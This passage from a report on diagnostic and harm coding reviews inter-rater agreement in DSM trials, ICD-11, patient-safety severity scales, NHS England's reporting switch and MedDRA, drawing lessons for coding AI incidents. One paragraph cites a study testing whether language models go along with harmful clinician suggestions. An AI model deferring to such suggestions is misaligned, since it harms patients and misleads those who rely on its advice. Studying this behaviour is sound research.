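A change of software may have caused some of this. Harb and colleagues used a program called Iris to select the underlying cause of death under ICD-10 and another, DORIS, under ICD-11. A third program, which sorted the results into disease groups, rejected many of the more detailed ICD-11 codes as invalid. The number of deaths attributed to diabetes was 414 under ICD-10 and 379 under ICD-11 with stem codes alone, but only 90 with the detailed codes.

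Changing the coding software can shift counts even when the classification stays the same. In *The role of dementia as cause of death*, Harteloh and Boukema found that dementia as an underlying cause of death rose by 18 percent when the Netherlands introduced the software Iris for its ICD-10 coding. Harb and colleagues recommend using the same program for both versions of the ICD, and would choose Iris for ICD-11. If an AI incident database adopted a new codebook and a new language model on the same day, its maintainers couldn't tell which one had changed the counts.

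## How psychiatry tested whether clinicians agree on DSM diagnoses

People who code death certificates work from diagnoses that a doctor has already written down. Since the middle of the last century, psychiatrists have tested the earlier step by checking whether two clinicians who see the same patient make the same diagnosis. Most of the best-known tests concern the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association first published in 1952. The association issued new editions in 1968 (DSM-II), 1980 (DSM-III), 1994 (DSM-IV) and 2013 (DSM-5), and revised the third edition in 1987. No blood test or scan can settle most psychiatric diagnoses. Clinicians have to rely on what patients tell them and how they behave, so the manual's wording of each category matters a great deal.

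### Poor agreement under the first two editions

In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Beck, Ward and colleagues, 1962), pairs of psychiatrists separately examined 153 patients and agreed on the specific diagnosis for 54 percent of them. When both said they were certain, agreement rose to 81 percent. About a decade later, a joint American and British project "shook the foundation of psychiatry", according to *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026). The project found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than their British colleagues, who were more likely to diagnose mood disorders.

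In *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis* (1974), the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss put the results of six earlier studies on a common scale by recalculating them using kappa. Across 18 diagnostic categories, the values ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a mean of 0.52. They considered agreement satisfactory only for mental deficiency, alcoholism and organic brain syndrome, no better than fair for psychosis and schizophrenia, and poor for everything else.

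Kirk and Kutchins (1994), in *The Myth of the Reliability of DSM*, point out that the numbers did not require that wording. Spitzer and Fleiss could have stressed that psychiatrists agreed more often than chance would predict in every category of every study. They had a reason to stress the failures, since they were developing a remedy, and Spitzer was about to lead the task force that wrote DSM-III.

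### Explicit criteria in DSM-III

DSM-II described many disorders in vague prose, and clinicians judged whether a patient fitted the description. DSM-III replaced this with lists of specific criteria and rules for how many a patient must meet. The current entry for alcohol use disorder, for example, lists 11 symptoms. A patient with two or three has the mild form, four or five the moderate form, and six or more the severe form. Two patients can therefore have the same diagnosis with no symptoms in common.

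DSM-III also ranked disorders. If a patient met the criteria for both schizophrenia and generalized anxiety disorder, the clinician recorded only schizophrenia. A rule like this removes one source of disagreement, as does Jiao and colleagues' rule allowing only one failure mode per AI incident. It also discards information, and later editions dropped many of the rankings after a large survey showed how much was being lost.

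*DSM-III field trials* (Spitzer, Forman and Nee, 1979) reported on the first phase of testing, with 281 adult patients. For the main psychiatric disorders, overall kappa was 0.78 when both clinicians attended the same interview and 0.66 when they interviewed the patient separately. For personality disorders and specific developmental disorders, it was 0.61 with joint interviews and 0.54 with separate ones. The published manual claimed "far greater reliability" than DSM-II.

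Kirk and Kutchins think the results did not justify the promise. The trials measured agreement on broad classes, so two clinicians counted as agreeing perfectly if one diagnosed paranoid personality disorder and the other diagnosed narcissistic personality disorder. Many samples were tiny. Six of the 13 kappas for children in the first phase were 1.0, but three of those came from a single patient each, and none came from more than four patients. Nobody had compared DSM-III directly with an earlier edition.

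Kirk and Kutchins also cite a later study by several of the manual's developers, who trained experienced interviewers at seven sites and gave them a standard set of questions. The average kappa was 0.61 among 390 psychiatric patients and 0.37 among 202 people outside psychiatric care. Kirk and Kutchins conclude that reliability had improved very little in three decades. Their criticism of the DSM-III trials is convincing, but this conclusion goes too far because it compares studies with different patients and different mixes of diagnoses, the same flaw they find in the claims for DSM-III. To measure the effect of the new criteria, researchers would have had to randomly assign clinicians to DSM-II or DSM-III and give both groups similar patients.

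### How the DSM-5 field trials worked

The association ran a more careful test for DSM-5, mostly in 2011. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) describes the design. At 11 hospitals and clinics, 2,246 patients had a first diagnostic interview, and more than 86 percent returned for a second between four hours and two weeks later, soon enough that few would have recovered or developed a new disorder. The researchers randomly assigned a different volunteer clinician from the site to each interview. Neither clinician had met the patient before or knew the other's conclusion. The clinicians interviewed in their usual way and then completed a computerized checklist of the DSM-5 criteria. Their training took about four hours, roughly what any clinician could expect after the manual was published.

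Clarke and colleagues wanted a standard error below 0.1 for each kappa, which would have required large random samples for rare diagnoses. For a disorder that affects 5 percent of patients, they would have needed about 28 patients with the disorder, and so a simple random sample of 560 people. Instead, they sorted patients into groups by their existing diagnoses or symptoms and drew extra patients from the rare groups. About 50 per group would be enough at any prevalence. In the analysis, they weighted each group by its share of the clinic's patients so that the oversampling did not distort the result. AI incident researchers could use the same method to test rare harm categories without coding thousands of records, provided that a first screening can find likely cases.

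*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports usable estimates for 23 diagnoses, ten of which are in the table.

| Diagnosis | Kappa, all sites | Lowest and highest site |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| Autism spectrum disorder | 0.69 | 0.66, 0.72 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63, 0.69 |
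| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.34, 0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39, 0.50 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | one site |
| Major depressive disorder, adults | 0.28 | 0.13, 0.42 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, adults | 0.00 | −0.04, 0.19 |

The version of kappa in these trials has a simple interpretation. If a share P of patients has a diagnosis, then

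chance of the diagnosis at the second interview, if the first clinician made it = kappa + P(1 − kappa)

chance of the diagnosis at the second interview, if the first clinician did not = P(1 − kappa)

Kappa is the chance that a second clinician makes a diagnosis when the first made it, minus the chance when the first did not. About 30 percent of patients at the adult sites had major depression, and kappa was 0.28. A patient whom the first clinician diagnosed with depression therefore had about a 50 percent chance of a depression diagnosis from the second, compared with 22 percent for other patients. For PTSD, at a prevalence of 44 percent, the chances were about 82 and 15 percent.

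The low figure for depression surprised people because the diagnosis is so common and familiar. The criteria had not changed from DSM-IV, so new wording cannot explain it. For generalized anxiety disorder, Regier and colleagues tried both the old criteria and the proposed new ones, and the results were similar. They attribute the low agreement mainly to overlapping disorders. One clinician may find that a patient meets the criteria for PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder, and record all four. Another may decide that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms and record only PTSD.

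The results from a site in Houston fit this explanation. At least one of the two clinicians diagnosed depression in 26 of the 43 patients sampled for PTSD and in 28 of the 57 sampled for depression. AI incidents with several harms pose the same difficulty. Two coders may both record that a chatbot user died, while only one also records the psychological harm that came before.

Some diagnoses also had very different kappas at different sites, even though all the clinicians used the same criteria. For mild neurocognitive disorder, kappa was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at the University of California, Los Angeles. For disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a new diagnosis for children with severe and persistent irritability, it was 0.49 at a site with many inpatients, and 0.06 and 0.11 at two sites with mostly outpatients. Regier and colleagues suspect that severe cases under long observation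 are easier to diagnose. People using an AI harm codebook might likewise agree well on fatal accidents but poorly on minor complaints, so a single kappa for the whole codebook could mislead.

### Why separate interviews lower agreement

When two clinicians interview a patient separately, they may ask different questions, and the patient may give different answers or feel better on the second day. Even if the clinicians apply the criteria identically, they can reach different diagnoses because they have different evidence. Two coders who read the same record have the same evidence, so they can disagree only about how to interpret it.

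In the DSM-III trials, kappa differed by 0.12 between the two designs. *Psychometric Properties of the Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women* reported a larger gap. For one disorder of sexual interest and arousal, kappa was 0.89 when the second diagnosis came from a recording of the first interview and 0.69 when it came from a new interview.

Standard questions can recover some of this loss. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* reports on 60 people who each completed a structured interview twice. Kappa was 0.77 for major depression and 0.71 for generalized anxiety disorder, far above the values in the DSM-5 trials. The comparison is loose because these were lifetime diagnoses. Only 13 people received the anxiety diagnosis in either interview, and the confidence interval for its kappa runs from 0.47 to 0.95. Still, the results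 suggest that much of the disagreement over depression in the DSM-5 trials arose from how clinicians gathered information and not from the criteria alone.

Coders of AI incidents usually read the same record, so their scores are best compared with the joint-interview figures. The 0.73 that Jiao and colleagues got for harm categories is more comparable to the 0.78 from joint interviews in the DSM-III trials than to the 0.66 from separate interviews. It doesn't include the variation that would arise if a second journalist had reported the same event and asked different questions.

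### The dispute over acceptable kappas

In January 2012, before the DSM-5 results came out, the statistician Helena Kraemer and several leaders of the DSM-5 effort published a commentary on what kappa values to expect. They argued that a kappa above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous" and one between 0.6 and 0.8 "cause for celebration". They considered 0.4 to 0.6 a realistic goal and 0.2 to 0.4 acceptable. They based these standards on other areas of medicine, where they had found only a few studies in which two doctors examined the same patient separately. In those studies, kappa was 0.36 to 0.60 for diagnosing anemia by looking at the inside of the eyelid, 0.39 to 0.43 for skin infections in children, and 0.07 to 0.26 for findings from pelvic examinations.

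Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012), in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, objected that psychiatric researchers had long treated agreement below 0.4 as poor. Because the DSM-III trials had reached 0.66 with separate interviews, Spitzer and colleagues considered 0.6 achievable in ordinary practice and any lower result a cause for concern. They also argued that it made little sense for psychiatry to adopt as its standard a level of agreement that the researchers who studied skin infections had themselves described as "poor".

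Kraemer and colleagues replied that the DSM-III figure was probably too high. Clinicians in those trials had chosen which patients to include, and the organizers had trusted them to work independently and to report every result. Only three diagnoses or groups of diagnoses seemed to have 25 or more cases. Kraemer and colleagues also defended kappas of 0.2 to 0.4, mainly for rare disorders, where a few random errors can obscure the signal.

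That defense does not apply to major depression, which 19 to 37 percent of patients had at the four adult sites that tested the diagnosis. Kraemer and colleagues were probably right that the older trials overstated agreement. But a comparison with eyelid inspection shows only how well doctors tend to agree, not whether a kappa of 0.28 is good enough for choosing a treatment or counting cases.

The final report labeled values from 0.2 to 0.4 "questionable" instead of acceptable, those from 0.4 to 0.6 "good", and those from 0.6 to 0.8 "very good". By those labels, 14 of the 23 diagnoses were good or very good. David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, told Psychiatric News (2012) that this "underscores that clinicians are comfortable using these new criteria". But 18 of the 23 were a cause for concern by Spitzer's standard. Spitzer and Fleiss had called agreement above 0.7 satisfactory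 in 1974, and only dementia exceeded that level.

The American Psychiatric Association had never promised to let the field trials decide which diagnoses to include. DSM-5 left out mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, which clinicians could not reliably tell apart from depression or anxiety, but it included disruptive mood dysregulation disorder despite an overall kappa of 0.25.

### What the ICD-11 studies add

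WHO ran its own trials for the chapter on mental disorders in ICD-11. Maj, Fiorillo and Luciano (2018), in *The ICD-11 developmental field study of reliability of diagnoses*, report on adult patients in 13 countries and conclude that clinicians agreed more than in earlier studies of the equivalent ICD-10 guidelines. A companion paper, *Clinical utility of ICD-11 diagnostic guidelines for high-burden mental disorders*, describes 339 clinicians who applied the guidelines to 1,806 patients and mostly found them easy to use.

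These results are not directly comparable with those of the DSM-5 trials. *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria* notes that the ICD-11 reliability studies had two clinicians attend the same interview. Other studies found gaps of 0.12 and 0.20 between designs, so an ICD-11 kappa of 0.70 and a DSM-5 kappa of 0.55 could reflect equally clear criteria. The comparison with ICD-10 is also uncertain because it relies on older studies with different clinicians and patients.

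A cleaner test of new wording gives the same cases to clinicians who use different versions. *The classification of feeding and eating disorders in the ICD-11* reports a study that randomly assigned 2,288 clinicians to use either the ICD-10 or the ICD-11 guidelines on a pair of written cases. Because the assignment was random, a difference in their diagnoses would reflect the guidelines and not the patients or the clinicians. This design is easy to copy with AI incident records and two versions of a codebook.

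Doctors can still disagree often when they diagnose from written cases. Boberg and colleagues gave 1,038 doctors in 19 countries two written cases each from a set of nine and asked them to choose each diagnosis from a list of 30 ICD-10 disorders. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.48, and two doctors who read the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55 percent of the time. Experience made no significant difference.

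Doctors' agreement with the researchers varied widely by case. For a typical case of bipolar disorder, 94 percent chose the researchers' diagnosis. For a case written as schizophrenia, 37 percent did, and 41 percent chose obsessive-compulsive disorder. ICD-10 gives schizophrenia precedence when a patient has symptoms of both, but many doctors seem to have focused on the obsessive symptoms.

The figure of 0.48 is probably not an upper bound for ordinary practice, although Boberg and colleagues suggest it may be, since every doctor had the same information. Four of the nine cases concerned schizophrenia or a related disorder, which doctors find especially hard to diagnose, and a typical clinic may see a smaller share of such cases. The researchers also didn't tell the doctors to check the criteria one by one. The study is better evidence that a rule of precedence has little effect if coders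 don't look it up.

### Agreement on a category that may not be valid

Clinicians could agree perfectly on a diagnosis that doesn't correspond to a real disorder. Regier and colleagues explain that to show it does, researchers look for other things that patients with the diagnosis share, such as the course of the illness, response to treatment, family history or laboratory results.

The DSM listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, when the American Psychiatric Association removed it after protests by gay activists. Two clinicians could easily have agreed on which patients were gay, but a high kappa would not have shown that those patients were ill.

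Kirk and Kutchins argue that psychiatrists concentrated on reliability partly because it looked easier to fix. In the 1960s and 1970s, critics such as the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz were attacking the concept of mental illness itself, and better agreement between clinicians did not answer them. Follette and Houts (1996) make a related criticism in *Models of Scientific Progress and the Role of Theory in Taxonomy Development*. They see the growing number of DSM categories as a sign that the underlying scheme is inadequate, which more precise criteria for each category would not fix.

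The usual reply is that reliability has to come first. Spitzer and Fleiss conceded that a reliable system may be invalid, but held that "assuredly an unreliable system must be invalid". If researchers test a drug on patients with a diagnosis that clinicians apply inconsistently, some of those patients would have received a different diagnosis from another clinician. If the drug then helps only some of the patients, the researchers can't tell whether the drug failed or the patients it didn't help were misdiagnosed.

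This is a good reason to fix unreliable categories before studying them, but Spitzer and Fleiss put it too strongly. Low agreement may mean that one interview provides too little evidence, and Regier and colleagues suggest that some diagnoses may need more than one assessment. Changes that improve validity can also reduce agreement. *The ICD-11 classification of personality disorders* raises this possibility for the new ICD-11 approach. Clinicians judge the overall severity of a personality disorder, and they may struggle when a patient shows features of several levels. Dropping a vague but important harm from an AI taxonomy because coders disagree about it would raise the average kappa but make the counts less informative.

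### Adding a diagnosis between editions

The association used to save most changes for a new edition, which could mean a wait of nearly twenty years. In December 2016 it opened a website where anyone can propose a change at any time. A steering committee screens the proposals, and specialists review the evidence for the promising ones. The public can comment before the association's governing bodies vote. The committee's chair, Paul Appelbaum, told Psychiatric News that the committee wanted substantively new and convincing data. Few proposals came at first, and *Process for Updating DSM-5 is Up and Running* (Psychiatric News, 2017) described them as minor.

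In 2013, DSM-5 listed a condition similar to prolonged grief disorder among those that needed further study, which gave researchers a common definition to test. The American Psychiatric Association added prolonged grief disorder as an official diagnosis in 2022, in a text revision of DSM-5. Adults can receive the diagnosis if intense grief persists at least 12 months after a death. ICD-11 has a disorder with the same name but requires only six months, so a person whose husband died eight months ago could have it under ICD-11 but not under DSM-5. Anyone comparing counts between the two systems would need to account for this difference.

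The American Psychiatric Association proposed larger changes in *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (January 2026). The manual would become the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*, and clinicians would record four things: the diagnosis, the patient's circumstances and functioning, any relevant biological markers, and symptoms that occur across many disorders. Clinicians with limited information could give a broader diagnosis.

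The next DSM is to be an online "living document", though WBHM (2026), a public radio station in Alabama, reported that the American Psychiatric Association had set no strict timeline. Frequent small updates would bring new evidence into use sooner, but they would make it harder to test the whole manual at once, as the DSM-5 trials tried to do for the most important changes in that edition. Each update would need its own reliability test, and clinical records would have to show which version the clinician used.

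## How patient-safety systems code harm, cause and severity

Hospitals ask staff to report when care goes wrong, for example when a nurse gives the wrong drug or a patient falls out of bed. Somebody then has to judge what harm the patient suffered, what caused it and how serious it was. Coding these reports resembles coding AI incidents more than diagnosis does, because the coder may have only a short written account that omits important facts. *Predicting Harm Scores from Patient Safety Event Reports* (Liang and Gong, 2017) used 2,919 reports from an American university health system, 1,766 of which had an "unknown" level of harm.

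### WHO's framework and the codes that followed

Reporting systems developed separately and used different terms for similar events. WHO tried to unify them with its International Classification for Patient Safety, published in 2009. Despite its name, this was a conceptual framework that defined terms such as "incident" and "harm" and divided the information about an incident into ten broad classes, including incident type, patient outcome and contributing factors. It did not give coders a finished list of codes with rules for choosing between them.

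Starting with a framework made sense because two databases can't share a code for near misses until the people who run them agree on whether a near miss is an incident. A framework also lets each system keep its own categories and map them onto shared concepts.

But anyone who wanted to count incidents still had to write the codes. *Harms from discharge to primary care*, which drew its sample from 42,729 English and Welsh general practice reports, built a classification "aligned with" WHO's and developed its own codes for incident types and contributing factors from the reports themselves. Another team could follow the same framework and end up with different categories and counts.

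*The three-part model for coding causes and mechanisms of healthcare-related adverse events* (Southern, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) already calls WHO's patient-safety classification "former". The classification's concepts and the Common Formats, standard reporting forms from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), helped to shape a set of codes in ICD-11.

### Harm, cause and mode in ICD-11

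ICD-10 has codes for injuries and for their external causes, but no systematic way to link the two. In ICD-11, a coder joins three parts into one string: the harm to the patient, the health care activity that caused it, and the mode, which is how the activity caused the harm.

In one of WHO's training examples, a patient is in hospital to have diabetes stabilized. A doctor mistakenly prescribes three times the usual dose of an antidiabetic drug, the patient receives it, and their blood sugar drops too low.

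| Part | What the coder records | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Hypoglycemia in the context of diabetes | 5A21 |
| Cause | A drug, with an extension code for "antidiabetic" | PL00&XM8S35 |
| Mode | Overdose | PL13.0 |

The full string is 5A21/PL00&XM8S35/PL13.0. An analyst can later count every overdose regardless of the harm, or every case of hypoglycemia regardless of the cause. If the overdose had not harmed the patient, the coder would have used a separate code, QA70.

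Causes fall into four groups: drugs and other substances, procedures, devices, and everything else, such as a fall in hospital. Each group has its own list of modes, which for devices includes functional failure, operator error, and a combination of the two. AI taxonomies could use a similar combined mode, which in the Baltimore case would cover both the detector's mistake and the missing human check.

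Modes can still overlap. In *Documentation of Drug-Related Problems with ICD-11* (Andrikyan, Jung-Poppe and colleagues, 2022), two pharmacists coded 100 drug problems from a German hospital and initially agreed on 88 percent of them, not corrected for chance. One of the ambiguous cases was a prescription for 40 milligrams of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, together with amlodipine, a blood pressure drug. German prescribing information limits simvastatin to 20 milligrams in this combination. A coder could reasonably call the mistake an overdose, a drug interaction or the use of a drug unsuitable for the patient, and ICD-11 has a mode for each.

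WHO's coding software caused more trouble than the ambiguous modes did. It permits only certain combinations of codes, to prevent impossible ones, but it also blocked some obvious ones, such as gastrointestinal bleeding from an overdose of the blood thinner warfarin. The pharmacists could fully record only 15 of 50 harmful drug reactions with the standard order of codes, but all 50 when they changed the order. That solves the problem for one hospital, but if every hospital finds its own workaround, the same event will be recorded as different strings of codes.

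### When the cause is unclear

The three-part code applies only if a patient was harmed during health care and the record documents a causal link to that care. *Decision algorithm for when to use the ICD-11 3-part model* (Eastwood, Khair and Southern, 2022) gives the example of a man who developed an irregular heartbeat three days after a knee replacement. His record does not document that the surgery caused it, so the coder records the heart condition and its timing, but no cause or mode.

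Under WHO's rules, words such as "after" and "following" do not establish a causal link. This probably helps coders agree with each other, since they can look for a word instead of making a medical judgment. But Andrikyan and colleagues point out that doctors commonly write "cough after initiation of ACE inhibitor treatment" because they suspect the drug, so coders who follow the rule will miss these cases even though they agree with each other. "After" is also ambiguous in news reports about AI. A headline may say that someone died "after" months of conversations with a chatbot, whether or not the reporter has evidence that the chatbot contributed.

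Causation was also the main obstacle when WHO's own advisers tested the three-part code. In *A World Health Organization field trial assessing a proposed ICD-11 framework* (Forster, Bernard and colleagues, 2017), they coded 45 written cases and could classify the harm in 31, but the cause and mode in only 20 of those. Clear mistakes in giving a drug were easy to classify, but pressure ulcers were hard because a frail patient may develop one even with good care. Forster and colleagues counted a case as classifiable if more than half of the coders could find a code for it, so the results don't show whether coders chose the same code.

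Early results from a Canadian trial give a better idea of agreement. Eastwood, Southern and colleagues (2018), in *Advancing data collection of hospital-related harms*, compared specialists who coded 1,009 hospital charts in ICD-11 with nurses who searched the same charts for 11 kinds of harm. Both groups found harm in 49 charts and no harm in 797, and they disagreed on the other 163. This is 84 percent raw agreement, which Eastwood and colleagues call consistent, but the kappa calculated from these counts, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.28. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the nurses worked from a fixed list of harms and the specialists did not. The two groups also differed in the cause and mode they assigned.

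### Three scales for severity

The oldest of three widely used severity scales comes from the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP). Its index has nine categories. Category A is for circumstances that could lead to an error, and B is for errors that never reached the patient. C and D are for errors that reached the patient but did no harm, with D for those that required extra monitoring. E and F are for temporary harm that needed treatment or a hospital stay, G is for permanent harm, H is for harm that required life-saving treatment, and I is for death.

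The index therefore measures both how far an error got and how much damage it did. Using weighted kappa would also mean accepting the order of its categories, which is debatable near the top, where a patient who needed resuscitation and recovered fully ranks above one with a permanent disability.

The AHRQ Harm Scale covers all kinds of patient-safety events. Since version 1.2, released in 2012, it has had five levels (no harm, mild, moderate, severe and death), with a separate rating for how long the harm is likely to last. WHO uses nearly the same five grades and defines them mostly by what happened after the incident. Mild harm needs minimal intervention, such as extra observation. Moderate harm needs more intervention or lengthens the hospital stay. Severe harm needs life-saving or other major treatment, shortens life expectancy or causes major lasting loss of function. Both moderate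 and severe harm can be permanent, so the coder has to decide whether a permanent loss of function is "major".

### How well coders agree on severity

Researchers have usually tested these scales by sending the same written scenarios to many people. *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) covers the NCC MERP index, and *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) covers two versions of the AHRQ scale. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* (2020), Lee, Yoon and colleagues gave nurses at two Korean hospitals a seven-level scale based mainly on NCC MERP's definitions.

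| Scale | Coders | Scenarios | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCC MERP, nine categories | 101 users of a medication-error database | 27 | 0.61 |
| NCC MERP, merged into six | The same 101 | 27 | 0.74 |
| AHRQ 1.1 | Hospital managers (survey sent to 921) | 9 | 0.51 |
| AHRQ 1.2 | Hospital managers (survey sent to 13,280) | 9 | 0.47 |
| Korean seven-level scale | 287 nurses | 9 | 0.21 |

Managers mostly confused levels in the middle of the scales. With AHRQ 1.1, they had trouble telling "injury limited to additional treatment" from "temporary harm", and an injury that needs treatment and then heals fits both. Version 1.2 removed that problem, but managers now confused moderate harm with mild or severe harm. Agreement rose for some scenarios and fell for others. In three of the nine scenarios, fewer than 60 percent of managers agreed on any one level with either version.

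The Korean nurses disagreed even about the most severe category. For a mislabeled specimen, 38 percent chose moderate harm, 23 percent chose severe harm and 36 percent chose "sentinel event", so two nurses picked at random would agree only about a third of the time. The questionnaire defined a sentinel event as an error that may have contributed to a patient's death. But hospitals also use the term for grave mistakes in general, and 71 percent of the nurses chose it for surgery on the wrong part of the body. Many of them may have used the term's familiar meaning instead of the questionnaire's definition. Coders could do the same if an AI codebook gives a technical meaning to a word like "critical".

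Merging the NCC MERP categories raised kappa from 0.61 to 0.74, although the confidence intervals overlap widely (0.41 to 0.81 and 0.56 to 0.90). Some rise is unsurprising, because merging can only turn disagreements into agreements. Merging is still worthwhile if nobody needs the lost distinctions. Experience may also improve agreement, as kappa for AHRQ 1.2 was 0.58 among the more experienced managers instead of 0.47.

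The NCC MERP study randomly assigned coders to use the index alone, a paper algorithm or a computer algorithm, and found no difference in agreement. A flowchart shows the coder which question to ask next, but it can't help if the scenario leaves out whether the harm was temporary.

Lee and colleagues blame poor training for the low agreement in Korea. Of the 287 nurses, 283 had received patient-safety training, but mostly through lectures and brochures, and only 14 percent had discussed cases. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, pharmacists coded the same patient records and then met to discuss their differences. When they started work, their lowest kappa for the severity of prescribing errors was 0.76, and a year later it was 1.0. The study had no comparison group, and people who work together for a year may develop unwritten shared habits. A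 new coder with the same codebook might agree with them much less.

Researchers can also raise the agreement score by testing only the clearer cases. In *Getting the whole story*, two coders graded harm in 101 reports from patients' complaints and reached a weighted kappa of 0.63, after leaving out reports with too little information on harm. Leaving those out is reasonable when testing the scale, but a database's maintainers have to decide how to handle unclear reports, so they should also publish how many there are and whether coders agree on which ones are unclear.

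### Avoidable harm and potential harm

Some reviewers have to judge whether better care would have prevented the harm. For *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, general practitioners looked for avoidable harm in prisoners' medical notes. They agreed on 92.9 percent of 3,447 cases, but kappa was only 0.12. Avoidable harm was rare, so nearly all of the agreement was on cases without it. The two figures imply that both reviewers saw avoidable harm in about 20 cases, while only one did in about 245.

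To identify "avoidable harm", a reviewer must judge whether the patient was harmed, whether care caused the harm and whether better care would have prevented it. When the study team reviewed 335 of the cases, kappa between the team and the practitioners was 0.37. The practitioners often saw harm where the team saw poor care that had done no harm. Asking for each judgment separately would not remove such disagreements, but it would show which judgments reviewers disagree on.

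Clinicians in one study agreed fairly well on potential harm, which should be harder still to grade because the coder has to imagine an outcome. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested whether language models repeat bad suggestions from a doctor. They wrote 259 ill-advised next steps for 61 published hospital cases, and clinicians graded the harm each could do on WHO's scale. Two clinicians independently graded 114 of the steps and agreed on 78.1 percent, with an unweighted kappa of 0.716. Linear weighted kappa was 0.805 and quadratic weighted kappa 0.881, so most disagreements must have been between neighboring grades. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's reviewers reached a quadratic weighted kappa of only 0.31.

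The clinicians had a great advantage over anyone who codes incident reports, because they could read the full case record, including the correct diagnosis. There were also only two of them, so the result is weak evidence of how a larger and more varied group would do.

WHO's definitions describe outcomes but not their likelihood. If a suggestion would probably cause a day of nausea but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing the patient, a coder could defend either "mild" or "death". An AI taxonomy that grades near misses needs a rule for this, such as grading the most likely outcome or the worst plausible one.

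When the two clinicians disagreed, Lopez and colleagues kept the more severe grade. This is a cautious choice for a safety test, but it would distort trends in severity. The 145 steps graded by only one clinician had no second grade that could raise their severity. If a database used this rule and double-coded more of its incidents each year, average severity would rise even if the incidents stayed the same.

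### England's new reporting system

Between 2021 and 2024, England's National Health Service (NHS) replaced its National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS) with Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE). The new system receives reports immediately rather than in batches uploaded by staff. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* compares average monthly reports from when the NRLS was dominant, up to September 2023, with those from the last six months of 2024.

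| Physical harm | Old system | New system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | +3.4% |
| Low | 52,780 | 68,544 | +29.9% |
| Moderate | 6,160 | 11,660 | +89.3% |
| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | +86.9% |
| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | +128.0% |

Total reports rose by about 13 percent, while reports of fatal incidents more than doubled. NHS England thinks a real increase in harm is unlikely. Under the old system, somebody checked the harm grades before the data became available. Staff may also be grading less accurately because the new system is unfamiliar, or giving less priority to reporting minor incidents. The mix of reporting organizations has also changed.

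These explanations are plausible, but nobody can say how much each contributed. Most organizations kept sending reports to the old system for a while after they joined the new one, so both databases may hold some of the same incidents. Any overlap could have been used for double coding, the method the American statisticians used to measure the effect of ICD-10. But the databases aren't directly linked, and NHS England has yet to work out how many reports are duplicates.

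The wording of the top grade may also matter. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* tells staff to choose "fatal" if the patient has died and the incident "may have contributed". The NHS England definition in the prison study is much narrower, covering only a death "directly attributed" to the incident. If staff used the narrower meaning in the old system, the new wording could account for a good part of the increase. NHS England says it did not intend to change the thresholds for physical harm, but coders respond to the wording they are given.

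The new system also grades psychological and physical harm separately, while the old one combined them in a single grade. If a hospital wrongly told a woman she had cancer and she was too distressed to work for a month, the old system could have counted this as moderate harm. The new one counts it as moderate psychological harm and no physical harm, so it drops out of the table above. This change alone should have reduced the moderate and severe counts, which makes their increase even more surprising.

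NHS England has left the psychological grades out of its analysis because it has little confidence in them while staff get used to the field. It still called the field experimental in its January to March 2026 figures, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHS England patient safety event data quarterly publication*. So the split has, for now, removed psychological harm from the published counts.

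The definitions of the psychological grades also overlap, which may add to the problem of unfamiliarity. For low physical harm, a case must meet every criterion on a list, and failing one moves it up a grade. For low psychological harm, it needs to meet only one, such as distress that requires no treatment beyond a single visit. If the woman with the wrong diagnosis never sought treatment, she would meet that criterion. She would also meet one for moderate harm, because the distress disrupted her normal activities for more than a few days. Two coders could therefore both follow the guidance and choose different grades. Requiring every criterion for the lowest grade, as the physical scale does, would fix this.

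## How MedDRA revises a drug-safety vocabulary twice a year

When someone falls ill after taking a medicine, the report may pass from a doctor to a drug company, a national regulator and an international database. They can pool reports only if they use the same name for the illness, and most of them take that name from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). WHO took almost thirty years to replace ICD-10, but MedDRA changes every March and September, so its maintainers have needed routine ways to keep old reports comparable with new ones.

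MedDRA belongs to the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry. According to ICH's *Introductory Guide MedDRA Version 27.1* (2024), companies used to code reactions with the ICD during trials and with other lists once the drug was on sale. Converting between lists could lose or distort data. ICH took up the problem in 1994 and released MedDRA to users in March 1999.

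### From a patient's words to one of 27 classes

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that her COVID-19 symptoms came back a few days after she finished a course of antiviral tablets. The table shows how MedDRA classifies her report at each of its five levels. The term counts come from ICH's *What's New MedDRA Version 25.1* (2022).

| Level | This report | Terms at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level term | COVID-19 rebound | 85,668 |
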